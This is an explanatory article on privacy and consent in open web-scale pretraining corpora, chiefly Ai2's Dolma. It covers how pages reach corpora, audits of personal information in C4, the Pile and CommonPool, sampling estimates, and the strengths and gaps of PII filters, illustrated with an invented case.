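# Privacy and consent in open web-scale pretraining corpora

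## What is an open pretraining corpus, and how do people end up in it?

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict text. An open corpus is one that its makers publish for anyone to download, search and train a model on. Most of the text in open corpora comes from ordinary web pages, such as news stories, forum threads and personal blogs. Those pages describe people, and the makers of the corpora did not ask their permission before including the pages.

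Dolma, an English-language corpus, is the main example here. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, built it to train its own OLMo models, first released it in August 2023, and documented the work in unusual detail. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) explain that they tried to match the data recipes behind other language models, as far as these were publicly known. What is true of Dolma is therefore probably broadly true of many corpora that companies keep private.

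### Why pretraining needs so much text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Dolma a token averages about three quarters of a word. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then checks which token does come next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token gets a higher probability in future. For a text of N tokens, training drives down the quantity

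loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. The procedure makes no distinction between general knowledge and facts about a private person. If a page gives a woman's name and then her street, the street is one more thing to predict.

A rule of thumb from 2022 is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. Developers now use far more, because more text keeps improving a model of a given size. Ai2 trained its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5.93 trillion tokens, about 850 per parameter. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares recent open models trained on 2 trillion to 36 trillion tokens.

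Only the web supplies text in such amounts. Dolma's web pages contain about 1.9 trillion words, while its books, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and Reddit posts contain about 130 billion in total. Reading the whole corpus at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take more than 17,000 years. Soldaini and colleagues call a full manual inspection infeasible.

### From a news story to a model

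Suppose a small-town newspaper reports a kitchen fire on Alder Street in 2021. The story names the resident, Carol Pruitt, a 58-year-old school bus driver who was at home recovering from heart surgery. The reporter got the details from the fire department and a neighbour, whose phone number appears at the end for anyone who wants to help. The story also quotes the mayor. Pruitt is in hospital and doesn't speak to the reporter. This story is invented, but real web pages reached Dolma through the steps described below.

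*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) names the actors along such a path. The paper is about CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned web images, but the roles fit text equally well. Pruitt is the data subject, the person the information is about. The newspaper is the uploader. The company that runs the newspaper's website is the site host, which sets the terms on which automated programs may copy its pages. Other sites may then repost the story.

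Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away in periodic snapshots. By February 2024, the collection held 97 snapshots and over 250 billion pages. Next, one of Common Crawl's programs fetches the fire story and stores it. If the newspaper deletes the story a year later, the copy remains in the snapshot.

Ai2 is the curator, the organisation that selects, cleans and publishes the corpus. In March 2023 its staff downloaded about a quarter of Common Crawl's snapshots, those from early 2020 to early 2023. Their software reduced each page to plain text, dropped pages that were not in English, removed duplicates and ran filters that detect phone numbers and email addresses but not names. The filters probably remove the neighbour's number, but they leave Pruitt's name, age, street and operation in the text. Removing duplicates helps her only a little,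 because it catches identical copies of an article on several news sites but not versions that another editor has reworded. Dolma also keeps the web address of each page as its identifier, so a reader can see where the story came from.

The distributor is Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts datasets and models. Downloading takes a few lines of code, which Ai2 provides on *Dolma 3 Pool*, the download page for a later version. The dataset user, perhaps a university laboratory or a company, then trains a model on the downloaded copy. The people who ask that model questions are one step further from the corpus.

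Pruitt has dealt with none of these organisations, including the newspaper. In the data sheet for the first version of the corpus, Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, in *Dolma* (2023), state that they did not directly inform the people who wrote the texts and, "following practices established in similar efforts", did not collect consent from people who might appear in them. They add that web server logs record Common Crawl's visits. A site's host can read those logs, but a person who is only described on a page cannot.

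*DataComp-LM* (2024) similarly reports that nobody notified the people whose data is in DCLM, another large web corpus. It also warns that private notes, medical information or letters may have reached the web without the person's consent, or because someone assumed the site was private. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) reports that the extent of consent varies among the many smaller collections that make up the Pile, an older corpus.

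### Terms for the information and the people

In corpus building, personally identifiable information (PII) usually means a short list of items that software can detect by their form, such as the neighbour's phone number. Personal data, the term in European law, is much broader and covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Pruitt's age and occupation are personal data, and would be even if the reporter had left out her name, since Alder Street is unlikely to have two bus drivers aged 58. A corpus can therefore be almost free of what curators call PII and still contain a great deal of personal data as the law defines it.

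Information about Pruitt's heart surgery is special-category data, which is personal data on health, religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters that European law protects more strongly. The mayor is a public figure, meaning a person with a role in public life. It is debatable whether a fire that makes the local news turns Pruitt into one, even for a week, and legal systems draw the line in different places.

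Consent means a person's free, informed and specific agreement to a use of their information. If Pruitt had signed a form allowing the newspaper to print her photograph with the story, she would have consented to the printing but not to training a language model, which the form did not mention.

### What Dolma contains

Dolma holds about 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. The counts below come from Soldaini and colleagues. The last column roughly describes what such sources usually contain, which nobody measured for Dolma as a whole.

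| Source | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Personal information it tends to carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 3,734 | 2,479 | Names, addresses, jobs, health and family matters, posted by the person or by someone else |
| GitHub (computer code) | 210 | 411 | Programmers' names and email addresses; passwords left in files by mistake |
| Reddit (social media) | 377 | 89 | First-person accounts of illness, relationships or money, often under a pseudonym |
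| Semantic Scholar (scientific papers) | 38.8 | 70 | Authors' names, employers and contact details |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 0.056 | 6.0 | Mostly people long dead |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 6.2 | 4.3 | Biographies, largely of public figures |
| Total | 4,367 | 3,059 | |

Web pages make up 81% of the tokens. The average web document is a little over 500 words, about the length of a short news story. The Reddit portion is much smaller but may be more personal. It covers posts from December 2005 to March 2023. Ai2 dropped comments under 500 characters to improve quality, but this also favours posts long enough to include details about the writer's life and the people in it.

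Other projects had collected some of this material before Ai2 got it. The Reddit posts came through Pushshift, an archive of the site, and the code came from the Stack, an existing collection. Part of the web text came from C4, an older corpus made from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Two curators may therefore have handled a given text between the website and the finished corpus.

### Dolma 3 and later releases

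Dolma 1.7 (April 2024) drew on a wider range of sources and was somewhat smaller, at 2.3 trillion tokens, according to VentureBeat's *AI2's open source OLMo model gets a more diversified dataset*. For its next models, Ai2 combined parts of that version, including papers and encyclopedia articles, with web pages from DCLM (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Dolma 3 followed in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the pool of cleaned text, which has 9.31 trillion tokens in almost 10 billion documents, from the mix that the models trained on.

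| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| GitHub code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
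| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

Because Ai2 repeated some texts, the mix can contain more of a source than the pool does. Ai2 used the web pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times, so a well-written page about a named person may appear in training repeatedly.

The web portion began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, and 9.7 billion remained after cleaning. Two thirds of the documents that passed the first filters were exact copies of others. Where pages were nearly identical, Ai2 kept the one crawled most recently. In Pruitt's case, that could be a repost of the story on another site.

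The academic PDFs came from Ai2's own web crawl, which focused on university sites and paper repositories. Ettinger and colleagues observe that a person's name and employer may appear both in a conference paper, which its authors meant for publication, and in a bank statement, which no model should train on. They tried to remove documents like the bank statement. The table doesn't list Reddit, but a shorter training stage after pretraining used quiz questions that a commercial model had rewritten from posts on academically relevant Reddit forums.

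Ai2 has kept publishing training data since. Its *Bolmo Mix* contains 172.7 billion tokens, mostly from the same sources as Dolma 3. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released five small models with their training data. According to its *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest model trained on 5.07 trillion tokens during pretraining.

### What the open licence covers

An open licence lets anyone use a work on conditions stated by whoever holds the rights in it. Dolma has been under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By) since April 2024, when it replaced Ai2's own, more restrictive licence. Open Data Commons summarises ODC-By as allowing people to share, adapt and build on a database if they give attribution.

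The full text, listed in SPDX's public catalogue of licences as *Open Data Commons Attribution License v1.0*, covers only rights in the database as a collection, including the separate right that European law gives to those who compile databases. It does not cover rights in the individual items, which Section 2.4 warns may fall under "copyright, patent, data protection, privacy, or personality rights". The preamble advises users that they may have to "clear other rights" before they go ahead.

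Ai2 could hardly have granted more, since nobody can license rights that belong to someone else. The licence is a contract between Ai2 and the person who downloads the corpus. Pruitt is not a party to it, and it doesn't determine whether anyone may use the story of her fire. Ai2 also gives no warranty that the contents infringe nobody's rights, so users have to judge that for themselves.

Within its limits, the permission is broad and hard to revoke. Section 3.1 of the licence expressly allows commercial use. The download page for Dolma 3 describes the data as "intended for research and educational use", but the licence doesn't restrict it to those uses. Section 9.5 lets Ai2 stop distributing the corpus, but everyone who already has a copy keeps the permission that came with it.

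CommonPool has a similar gap. Its curators meant it for academic research but released it under a licence that permits commercial use. Hong and colleagues point out that the licence covers a table of image addresses and captions, not the images.

### Why openness cuts both ways

Publishing a corpus lets outsiders check it. Hong and colleagues could look for passport numbers and résumés in CommonPool because they could download it. With a closed corpus, outsiders can only query the model and guess at what went in. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who traced a model's social reasoning back to its training data and found that dialogue-rich writing about personal relationships had an outsized influence. This matters for privacy because such writing, unless it is fiction, is often about real people.

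Anyone else can use the same access. Soldaini and colleagues recognise that a corpus can put individuals at risk by making information about them easier to reach and by helping someone train a model that discloses it. Curators have no technical means of recalling copies that people have already downloaded. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Download counts include repeat visits and automated programs, so the number of people holding a copy is unknown but certainly lower.

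The makers of LAION-5B, an earlier image collection, offered a public search tool so people could find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues note that someone collecting information about another person could use the tool just as easily. By 2025 the search site was no longer accessible, though anyone could still run its code on their own computer.

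## How much personal information do these corpora contain?

Auditors search a corpus with software and check some of the matches by hand. The check lets them estimate precision, the share of matches that are correct. They can rarely measure recall, the share of real items that the search finds, because someone would first have to find every item by reading. The counts below therefore include a roughly known share of false matches and leave out an unknown number of real items.

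### First counts in C4 and the Pile

In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) defined personal information and estimated how much of it two major corpora contain. They believed they were the first in machine learning to attempt this. They divided personal information into six types. The last column shows how these apply to the invented story of Carol Pruitt's kitchen fire.

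| Type | Definition | In the fire story |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-centred | True of a person at birth and mostly hard to change, such as nationality or caste | Pruitt is a woman |
| Society-centred | Develops during life and counts in many countries as a special status, such as immunisation status | She is a heart patient |
| Social-based | Membership of a group, such as a team or university | She works for the local school |
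| Character-based | Letters and digits that often identify one person or a few, such as an email address | Her name; the neighbour's phone number |
| Records-based | Documents that are not generally available, such as health records | None, though the hospital holds some |
| Situation-based | Time and place | Alder Street on the day of the fire |

They also set out four levels of risk. Information is low risk if it fits a large group of people ("a woman") and medium risk if it fits a small group and reveals nothing sensitive ("a school bus driver in this town"). It is high risk if it singles out one person or reveals something sensitive about a small group. It is extreme risk if it singles out one person and reveals something sensitive about them, such as Pruitt's name next to a mention of her operation.

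Of the six types, the team counted only character-based items, which are dangerous if misused and follow patterns that software can find. They searched all 365 million documents in C4 and all 211 million in the Pile, once with Presidio, a Microsoft program that combines fixed patterns with trained models, and once with regular expressions, which are written patterns such as "three digits, a hyphen, four digits". The researchers themselves then checked 200 random matches from C4 for each type and tool, because hiring annotators would have shown private details to more people.

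The table gives the Presidio results for C4. The last column multiplies the matches by the precision.

| Item | Matches | Precision | Implied real items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.44 billion | 52% | 751 million |
| Phone numbers | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 18.7 million |
| Email addresses | 9.1 million | 99% | 9.0 million |
| US bank account numbers | 7.1 million | 0.5% | 36,000 |
| US social security numbers | 2.4 million | 0% | None confirmed |
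| IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) | 1.9 million | 26% | 490,000 |
| Credit card numbers | 61,000 | 2.5% | 1,500 |
| International bank account numbers | 4,800 | 98.5% | 4,700 |

The figures for phone numbers and email addresses are fairly solid, but the one for US bank accounts is based on a single correct match in a sample of 200. C4 could contain as many as 35,000 social security numbers even though the measured precision was 0%, because if 1.5% of the matches were real, a sample of 200 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. The researchers did come across a page that listed dead people's social security numbers with their names and locations.

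They also opened the 100 documents with the most matches, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were dumps of mobile phone numbers with the owners' full names. Eight were US voter lists with names, addresses and voter numbers, and five were transaction logs from bank accounts. More than 40 were false alarms, such as lists of book or product numbers. But about 98% of the documents with any match had six or fewer.

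### Ten corpora and a recount

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses using the same set of regular expressions, which makes the corpora easier to compare. They checked 100 random matches for each kind of information in each corpus and scaled the totals by the share that were correct. The table shows the six general text corpora. The other four consist of scientific papers, code and image captions. A token here is roughly a whole word.

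| Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Email addresses (millions) | Email addresses per million tokens | Phone numbers (millions) | Precision for phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 7.8 | 0.36 | 47 | 0.53 | 87% |
| C4 | 154 | 7.6 | 49 | 19.7 | 92% |
| The Pile | 286 | 19.8 | 69 | 38 | 65% |
| OSCAR | 476 | 62.8 | 132 | 107 | 91% |
| RedPajama | 1,024 | 35.2 | 34 | 70.2 | 94% |
| mC4-en | 2,703 | 201 | 74 | 4,000 | 66% |

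For C4, the results are close to those from Presidio. The count of 4 billion phone numbers in mC4-en is harder to believe, because it comes to about one per document, compared with one for every 19 documents in C4.

Dolma is not among the ten corpora. Its web pages hold about 1.9 trillion words, and at the rates in the table they would contain between 65 million and 250 million email addresses before any masking. This estimate is rough because the rates differ fourfold between corpora that all draw heavily on the web.

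These totals also include many items that reveal little about anyone's private life. Pattern matching cannot distinguish a private mobile number from a shop's number. In C4, Elazar and colleagues found a cluster of near-identical pages from a reverse phone lookup site, each with a different number.

The amount of personal information found in the Pile depends heavily on the patterns used to detect it. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) recounted it with stricter detectors in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. The new detectors reject a possible phone number if another digit follows it, if the area code does not exist, or if nearby text suggests a part number or an ISBN. The researchers checked 1,750 matches from the old and new detectors across five kinds of source, and arrived at 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and about 278,000 phone numbers, plus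 some 29,000 written with the +1 country code.

The email figure is about a third lower than the one from 2023, and the IP figure is slightly higher. The phone figure has fallen from 38 million to about 0.3 million. Elazar's team accepted 65 of the 100 phone matches they checked in the Pile, whereas the 2026 team accepted almost none from the same detector. The two teams may have drawn their samples differently or judged doubtful cases differently. Some cases are confusing, such as 2147483647, which is the largest value a signed 32-bit integer can hold but also has ten digits and begins with the area code for Dallas. Until someone explains the gap, the phone counts for the other corpora deserve less trust than the email counts.

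### Passports, résumés and photographs in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues counted strings and also looked at the documents themselves. In April 2025 they downloaded CommonPool's small version, a random 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, with the default settings. About 21% of the image links no longer worked.

Software then read any text inside the images. In a test on 100 images, it recovered about 68% of the words, so the later searches could not find anything in the words it missed. The auditors ran Presidio on both the captions and the text from the images. It flagged 1.3 million names in captions and 3.3 million in images, along with thousands of supposed identity and bank numbers. Many of these flags were wrong, so the auditors used them and simple keyword searches only to pick out candidates. In their findings on documents and sensitive captions, they counted an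 item only after one of them had looked at it.

Auditors of CommonPool confirmed that it contained credit cards, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, though most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities. One social security number was in an image of a military document. The auditors traced the image to a social media account under the name of the person in the document, so that person may well have posted it. But CommonPool had taken its copy from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the image out of the dataset.

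In 142 cases, the text gave a person's full name together with their religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation. One caption named a high school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview for the article and sent in the photograph. Other images showed children's passports and birth certificates. Another showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. These images often came from news stories or blogs, where a parent may have agreed to that particular use.

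For résumés the auditors went step by step:

1. A keyword search found 3,770 images, of which 3,634 downloaded.
2. After removing anything illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, 805 remained.
3. For each of these, the auditors looked for a public profile or news item that matched the résumé on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year. They found one for 168.

The 168 therefore leave out real people who have no public profile. Most of these résumés gave a phone number, email address and postal address. Some listed disabilities, criminal records or government identity numbers. Some also gave details of other people, such as referees' phone numbers or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

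Photo files can also contain hidden tags that a camera adds automatically. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The auditors examined 5,000 of them, and 28.6% had an exact latitude and longitude. If those 5,000 are typical, the full CommonPool has about 29 million images with a precise location. About 6% of the images with a precise location also had a full name in the tags.

### The faces that blurring missed

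CommonPool's curators tried to protect the people in its images. They ran the SCRFD face detector on every image and published the position of each face it found. The download script blurs these faces by default, but users can turn off the blurring and can also use the published positions to extract the faces.

Before release, the curators had measured SCRFD's recall at about 91%. To see what it missed, the auditors ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The auditors looked at all 1,445:

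- 854 showed a real human face
- 357 showed a drawing or cartoon
- 234 showed no face at all

Scaling the 854 images up to the whole corpus gives an estimate of at least 100 million images with unblurred faces. This estimate leaves out any face that both detectors missed. Most of the unblurred faces are small, under 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), and it would be hard to recognise anyone from the face alone. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, 155 came with a location, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13.

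### From a sample to the whole corpus

Suppose that auditors find k items in a random sample of n, and the corpus has N. For rare items,

estimate = N × k / n

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × (N / n) × √k.

The range uses a square root because the count of a rare item varies between random samples by about the square root of its average. The factor of 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true value in 95% of samples.

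For the résumés, k is 168 and N / n is 1,000, so the estimate is 168,000. The square root of 168 is about 13, which gives a margin of about 25,000 and a range of roughly 142,000 to 194,000, as reported in one version of the paper. The more estimates a paper makes, the more likely it is that at least one range misses the true value. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni adjustment, widens all the ranges. With a factor of about 2.5 instead of 1.96, the range for résumés becomes 136,000 to 200,000. The latest version therefore reports at least 136,000 résumés, based on the same 168 documents as the lower limit of 142,000.

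The estimate for faces uses the same method. Each image in the sample of 100,000 represents 128,000 images in the corpus, so 854 faces in the sample scale up to an estimated 109 million, with an adjusted range of 100 to 119 million.

The margin of error depends mainly on how many items the auditors found. For k items, it is 1.96 / √k as a proportion of the estimate, which is about 7% for 854 faces, 15% for 168 résumés and 27% for the 52 unblurred faces with a name. Scaling up from those 52 faces gives about 6.7 million such images in CommonPool, but the true number could easily be 5 million or 8 million.

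These ranges account only for random sampling error, not for résumés that the keyword search missed or images that had disappeared by 2025. They also refer to images rather than people, and at least 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

### How far this applies to Dolma

CommonPool and Dolma both draw on Common Crawl, and a news story or blog post can end up in either. The text that links a student's name to a queer event is therefore as likely to be in a text corpus such as Dolma as in CommonPool, probably with the rest of the article around it. The same is true of a résumé published as an ordinary web page.

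Ai2's software reduces each web page to plain text, which removes most scanned passports, faces and location tags. Dolma 3 is a partial exception because its PDFs can include personal documents.

These rates don't transfer from image datasets to text corpora. Of the 168 résumés, 134 came from three image-hosting domains, which contain little text. But captions are short, while the average web document in Dolma has about 500 words and can include personal details such as a diagnosis, a divorce and the names of the children.

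### Stories without a number

In the fire story, a search for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses would count only the neighbour's phone number and miss the sentence about Pruitt's heart surgery. Presidio would probably also flag the names of Pruitt and the mayor, but would treat both names the same way.

Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026), in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, searched 2.61 million Japanese pages from Common Crawl for facts that Japanese law gives extra protection, such as an identifiable person's health, disability, beliefs, race or criminal record. A name-recognition program found at least one name in 1.06 million of the pages. Two small language models then checked those pages for sensitive facts, and both flagged 2,373 of them. After a larger model reviewed these and the researchers corrected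 its unusable answers by hand, 1,216 pages remained. The largest groups were medical history (377), disability (316) and criminal proceedings (143). Two people checked 954 of the pages and found about 90% of the labels correct.

That is about one page in 2,100, but the true rate is probably higher, because the team chose its method to avoid false alarms. One of the small models, used alone, flagged 72,262 pages. The researchers checked 100 of these and found that 11 had been flagged correctly, which suggests nearly 8,000 real cases, or about one page in 330. Because this estimate rests on only 11 correct matches, it could be off by half in either direction.

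If English pages were similar to the Japanese ones, Dolma's 3.7 billion web documents would include between 1.7 million and 11 million that reveal something sensitive about a named person. The comparison is loose because Japanese sites may publish different things and their pages are probably longer. Still, it suggests that the format-based counts miss millions of pages that reveal sensitive information, such as someone's illness or arrest.

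Language models are better suited to this search than fixed patterns, but they also make mistakes. When Minamoto and colleagues had the larger model search for these facts without any examples, about 70% of the pages it flagged did contain them. Most of the others discussed illness, crime or disability without linking it to an identifiable person. The name and the sensitive fact are often far apart on the page, and the model has to infer whether the fact is about that person.

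Even the Japanese search began with names, so it discarded pages that contained none, including those that identified a person in another way. In a 2000 study cited by Subramani and colleagues (2023), the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney concluded that gender, date of birth and postal code together are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. If the fire story had identified Pruitt only by her age, job and street, the search would have dropped the page at the first step unless it contained someone else's name.

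## What do the builders filter out, and what gets past the filters?

Soldaini and colleagues at Ai2 modelled Dolma on the data recipes of earlier language models, whose published descriptions hardly mention removing personal information. They added a filter for it anyway, to reduce the risks of releasing the data. The filter covers email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but not names, street addresses or medical details.

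### Dolma's filter, step by step

The filter finds email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with regular expressions, the kind of text patterns that auditors also use to count them. The email pattern matches characters on both sides of an @ sign. The phone pattern matches groups of three, three and four digits, with or without brackets, hyphens or dots. The IP pattern matches four numbers from 0 to 255 separated by dots.

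What happens to a match depends on where the text came from.

| Part of Dolma | What Ai2 did |
|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl and C4) | Replaced each match with a placeholder if the page had five or fewer; dropped the page if it had six or more |
| Code from GitHub | The same, and also dropped any file in which a second program, detect-secrets, found something like a password or access key |
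| Reddit posts | Dropped any post with a match |
| Scientific papers, books, Wikipedia | Did not run the filter |

Soldaini and colleagues drop pages with many matches because they expect such pages to reveal other kinds of PII. The lists of phone owners and voters that auditors found in C4 support this expectation. They also remove whole Reddit posts because many are short, but the data sheet in the same paper contradicts this by describing masking for Reddit.

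Each kind of item has its own fixed placeholder, which Ai2 adds to the vocabulary of the models it trains on Dolma. A model can then learn that an email address appeared at a certain point in a sentence, but not which address it was.

Steps taken for other purposes also remove some personal information. Ai2 cut the copyright notices, which often name the programmer, from the top of code files. It also discarded Reddit posts that their authors had deleted.

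The patterns miss some personal data, such as an email address written as "dana at example dot org". They also miss a London phone number in its usual form, because its digits fall into groups of three, four and four. Other matches aren't personal data at all. A four-part software version number can look like an IP address, and a ten-digit ISBN can look like a phone number. A filter could therefore remove a library page that lists six of these ISBNs as if it were a phone directory.

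### A blog post goes through the filter

Suppose Carol Pruitt's niece Dana writes a blog post after the kitchen fire. She says that her aunt, Carol Pruitt of 14 Alder Street, has heart failure and needs a new kitchen, and that anyone who wants to help can write to dana@example.org.

The filter replaces only Dana's email address, which she published so that people would use it. In the corpus, the post still includes Pruitt's name, street, house number, and diagnosis.

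If Dana had added the phone numbers of six volunteers, the filters would have removed the whole page, including Pruitt's diagnosis. If she had posted the same appeal on Reddit, the email address alone would have been enough to remove it, but without that address the whole post could have stayed in. Whether the filters remove Pruitt's diagnosis therefore depends on how many of other people's contact details are on the page.

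Masking also does little to stop someone who is looking for Dana's email address. Dolma keeps each page's URL, and Soldaini and colleagues point out that users can match it against Common Crawl's files to recover the original text. That would reveal the address even if Dana had since deleted the post. Masking mainly keeps the address out of the Dolma text used to train models.

### How much text did the filter change?

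According to Soldaini and colleagues, masking affected 0.02% of documents (one in 5,000) and removal affected 0.001% (one in 100,000). According to an appendix, these are shares of the documents in the 25 Common Crawl snapshots that Ai2 used.

Soldaini and colleagues' August 2023 data sheet gives different figures, 0.05% "tagged for masking" and 0.11% "tagged for removal", but does not say what these are percentages of. The later paper repeats them in its own data sheet alongside the new figures, without explaining the difference.

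One possible explanation is that the older figures are shares of text rather than of documents. Several nearby entries in the later data sheet are percentages of characters. By that measure, a masked phone number adds only about a dozen characters to the total, while a dropped page adds all of its text. Removal could then have the higher percentage even if Ai2 dropped far fewer pages than it masked. The older figures would be odd as shares of documents, since about 98% of the C4 documents with any match had six or fewer matches.

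The audits of C4 also fit this reading. An average web page in Dolma has about 2,600 characters, and 0.05% of that is 1.3 characters. If a typical email address or phone number has 15 characters, Ai2 masked about one item for every 11 or 12 pages. In C4, Elazar and colleagues found one item for every 13 pages.

The figure of 0.02% of documents is harder to explain. At C4's rate, more than 1% of pages should contain a match, even if each of those pages had five matches. The 0.02% may be a share of all the pages in the 25 snapshots, including the duplicates and foreign-language pages that Ai2 discarded. At Common Crawl's average snapshot size, that would be about 64 billion pages, and 0.02% of them is 13 million, or 0.35% of the web pages in the finished corpus. This is closer to the rate in C4 but still below it. The published figure is therefore weak evidence that contact details are rare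 in web text.

Ai2 also tested whether the choice between masking and removal affects model performance. It trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and found no difference. Soldaini and colleagues had expected this because the filter changed so little text. The tests measured how well the models answered benchmark questions and predicted text, not how often they disclosed personal details. They also can't show how a much broader filter would affect performance.

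### Precision and recall

The auditors' two measures of accuracy also apply to filters:

precision = correct matches / all matches

recall = correct matches / all real items

Suppose a corpus contains 108 real phone numbers. A filter flags 90 strings, of which 81 are phone numbers and 9 are book numbers. Its precision is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/108, or 75%. Removing the 9 book numbers loses a little harmless text, but the 27 phone numbers the filter missed stay in the corpus.

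A looser pattern usually raises recall and lowers precision. Counting PII requires good precision, or at least a known one, but protecting people depends mainly on recall. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) puts recall first for this reason. The study used 440 documents from planning applications in which local officials had marked the personal details before publication, so the researchers knew what a program should find. They report recall of 0.90 and 0.97 for names in two sets of results, and 0.85 and 0.94 for addresses.

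These are good scores, but even a small miss rate leaves many items in a large corpus. The audit of C4 by Subramani, Luccioni and their team implies that it contains about 751 million real names. A detector with 97% recall would miss 22 million of them, and one with 90% recall would miss 75 million. Recall would probably be lower on web pages, which are more varied than planning documents. CommonPool's face detector also missed many faces.

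Recall also depends on what counts as a real item. In Dana's blog post, Dolma's filter has perfect recall for email addresses. But if the name, the street address and the diagnosis count too, the filter finds one of four personal details, so its recall is 25%. Dolma's builders chose their three types because software can detect them with high precision, but that precision doesn't measure how much harm each type can do.

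Switching to a better-known tool does not necessarily solve this. *LeakageBench* (2026), a test set of 500 scanned pages such as invoices and emails, lists which types of personal information each detector could report in the configuration tested. Presidio, the Microsoft program that auditors ran on C4, could report 21% of the types overall, including all the direct identifiers, a third of the contextual details and none of the "linkage" group. GLiNER, a family of trained detection models, could report nearly all the types. These figures show only what the tools were set up to look for, so a tool with full coverage could still miss most of the items on a page.

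### What detection costs at this scale

Soldaini and colleagues judged Presidio impractical for a corpus of Dolma's size and accepted some loss of accuracy in exchange for speed. In a test with C4's filtering rules, their software needed 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, one rented machine with 192 virtual processors could process Dolma's 200 terabytes of raw text in about five days.

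A language model needs far more computing for each page. Ai2's later paper *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt et al., 2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter model converts a million PDF pages to plain text for $190. As a rough estimate, a similar model could read Dolma's 3.7 billion web pages for about $710,000 at the same price per page.

That is probably too high for PII detection, because converting a page means writing out all of its text, while a detector can give a short answer. For comparison, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing for the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model would cost $2.75 million at rental prices. Having a language model check every page would have been expensive for a nonprofit in 2023, but not impossible. Presidio also needs much less computing than a 7-billion-parameter model, and Subramani and Luccioni's team had already run it on all of C4,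 which has about a tenth as many documents as Dolma's web portion.

Ai2 did use trained models elsewhere in the same pipeline. It ran two small classifiers over the sentences of Dolma's web pages to find hate speech and obscene content. Both used fastText, a method that classifies text mainly by its words and short phrases and runs quickly on ordinary processors. For Dolma 3, Ai2 trained a fastText model to imitate a larger model that sorts pages by topic, so that Ai2 could label billions of pages.

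Someone could build a privacy filter the same way, by having a large model label a sample of pages and training a fast one on the results. The fast model would probably be good at recognising pages about illness or arrests. It would be worse at telling whether a named person has the illness, since the name and the illness may appear paragraphs apart. A slower model could then check only the pages the fast one flagged.

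### How Dolma 3 screens PDFs

For the PDFs in Dolma 3, Ai2 moved from matching strings to judging documents. The filter targets sensitive information that is risky on its own, such as a government identity number or a login, and information that links a specific person to their medical, biographical, employment, educational or location details.

Taken literally, the second target would remove most scientific papers, because they name their authors and say where they work. Ettinger and colleagues therefore ask whether a document's type is "intended for public dissemination". Human annotators helped decide which types are unsuitable and which personal details to look for. The software then works through each PDF as follows:

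1. Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google, reads the first page. It determines whether the page contains sensitive standalone information or links sensitive details to an individual.
2. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller version, reads the first 5,000 characters and assigns labels that describe the type of document.
3. A set of rules combines the two results. A document with personal information stays if its type is normally public and goes if it is not.

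The filter removed about 7.6 million (4.9%) of the 156 million PDFs Ai2 had at this point, leaving 148 million. Later quality filters, including one that removed documents made up largely of tables, reduced the total to 108 million.

The contents of such a crawl make the need for the filter clearer. Poznanski and colleagues had a language model classify 707 pages from an Ai2 crawl of about 240 million PDFs. About 60% were academic, 12% were brochures and 11% were legal documents. The rest included tables, diagrams and slides.

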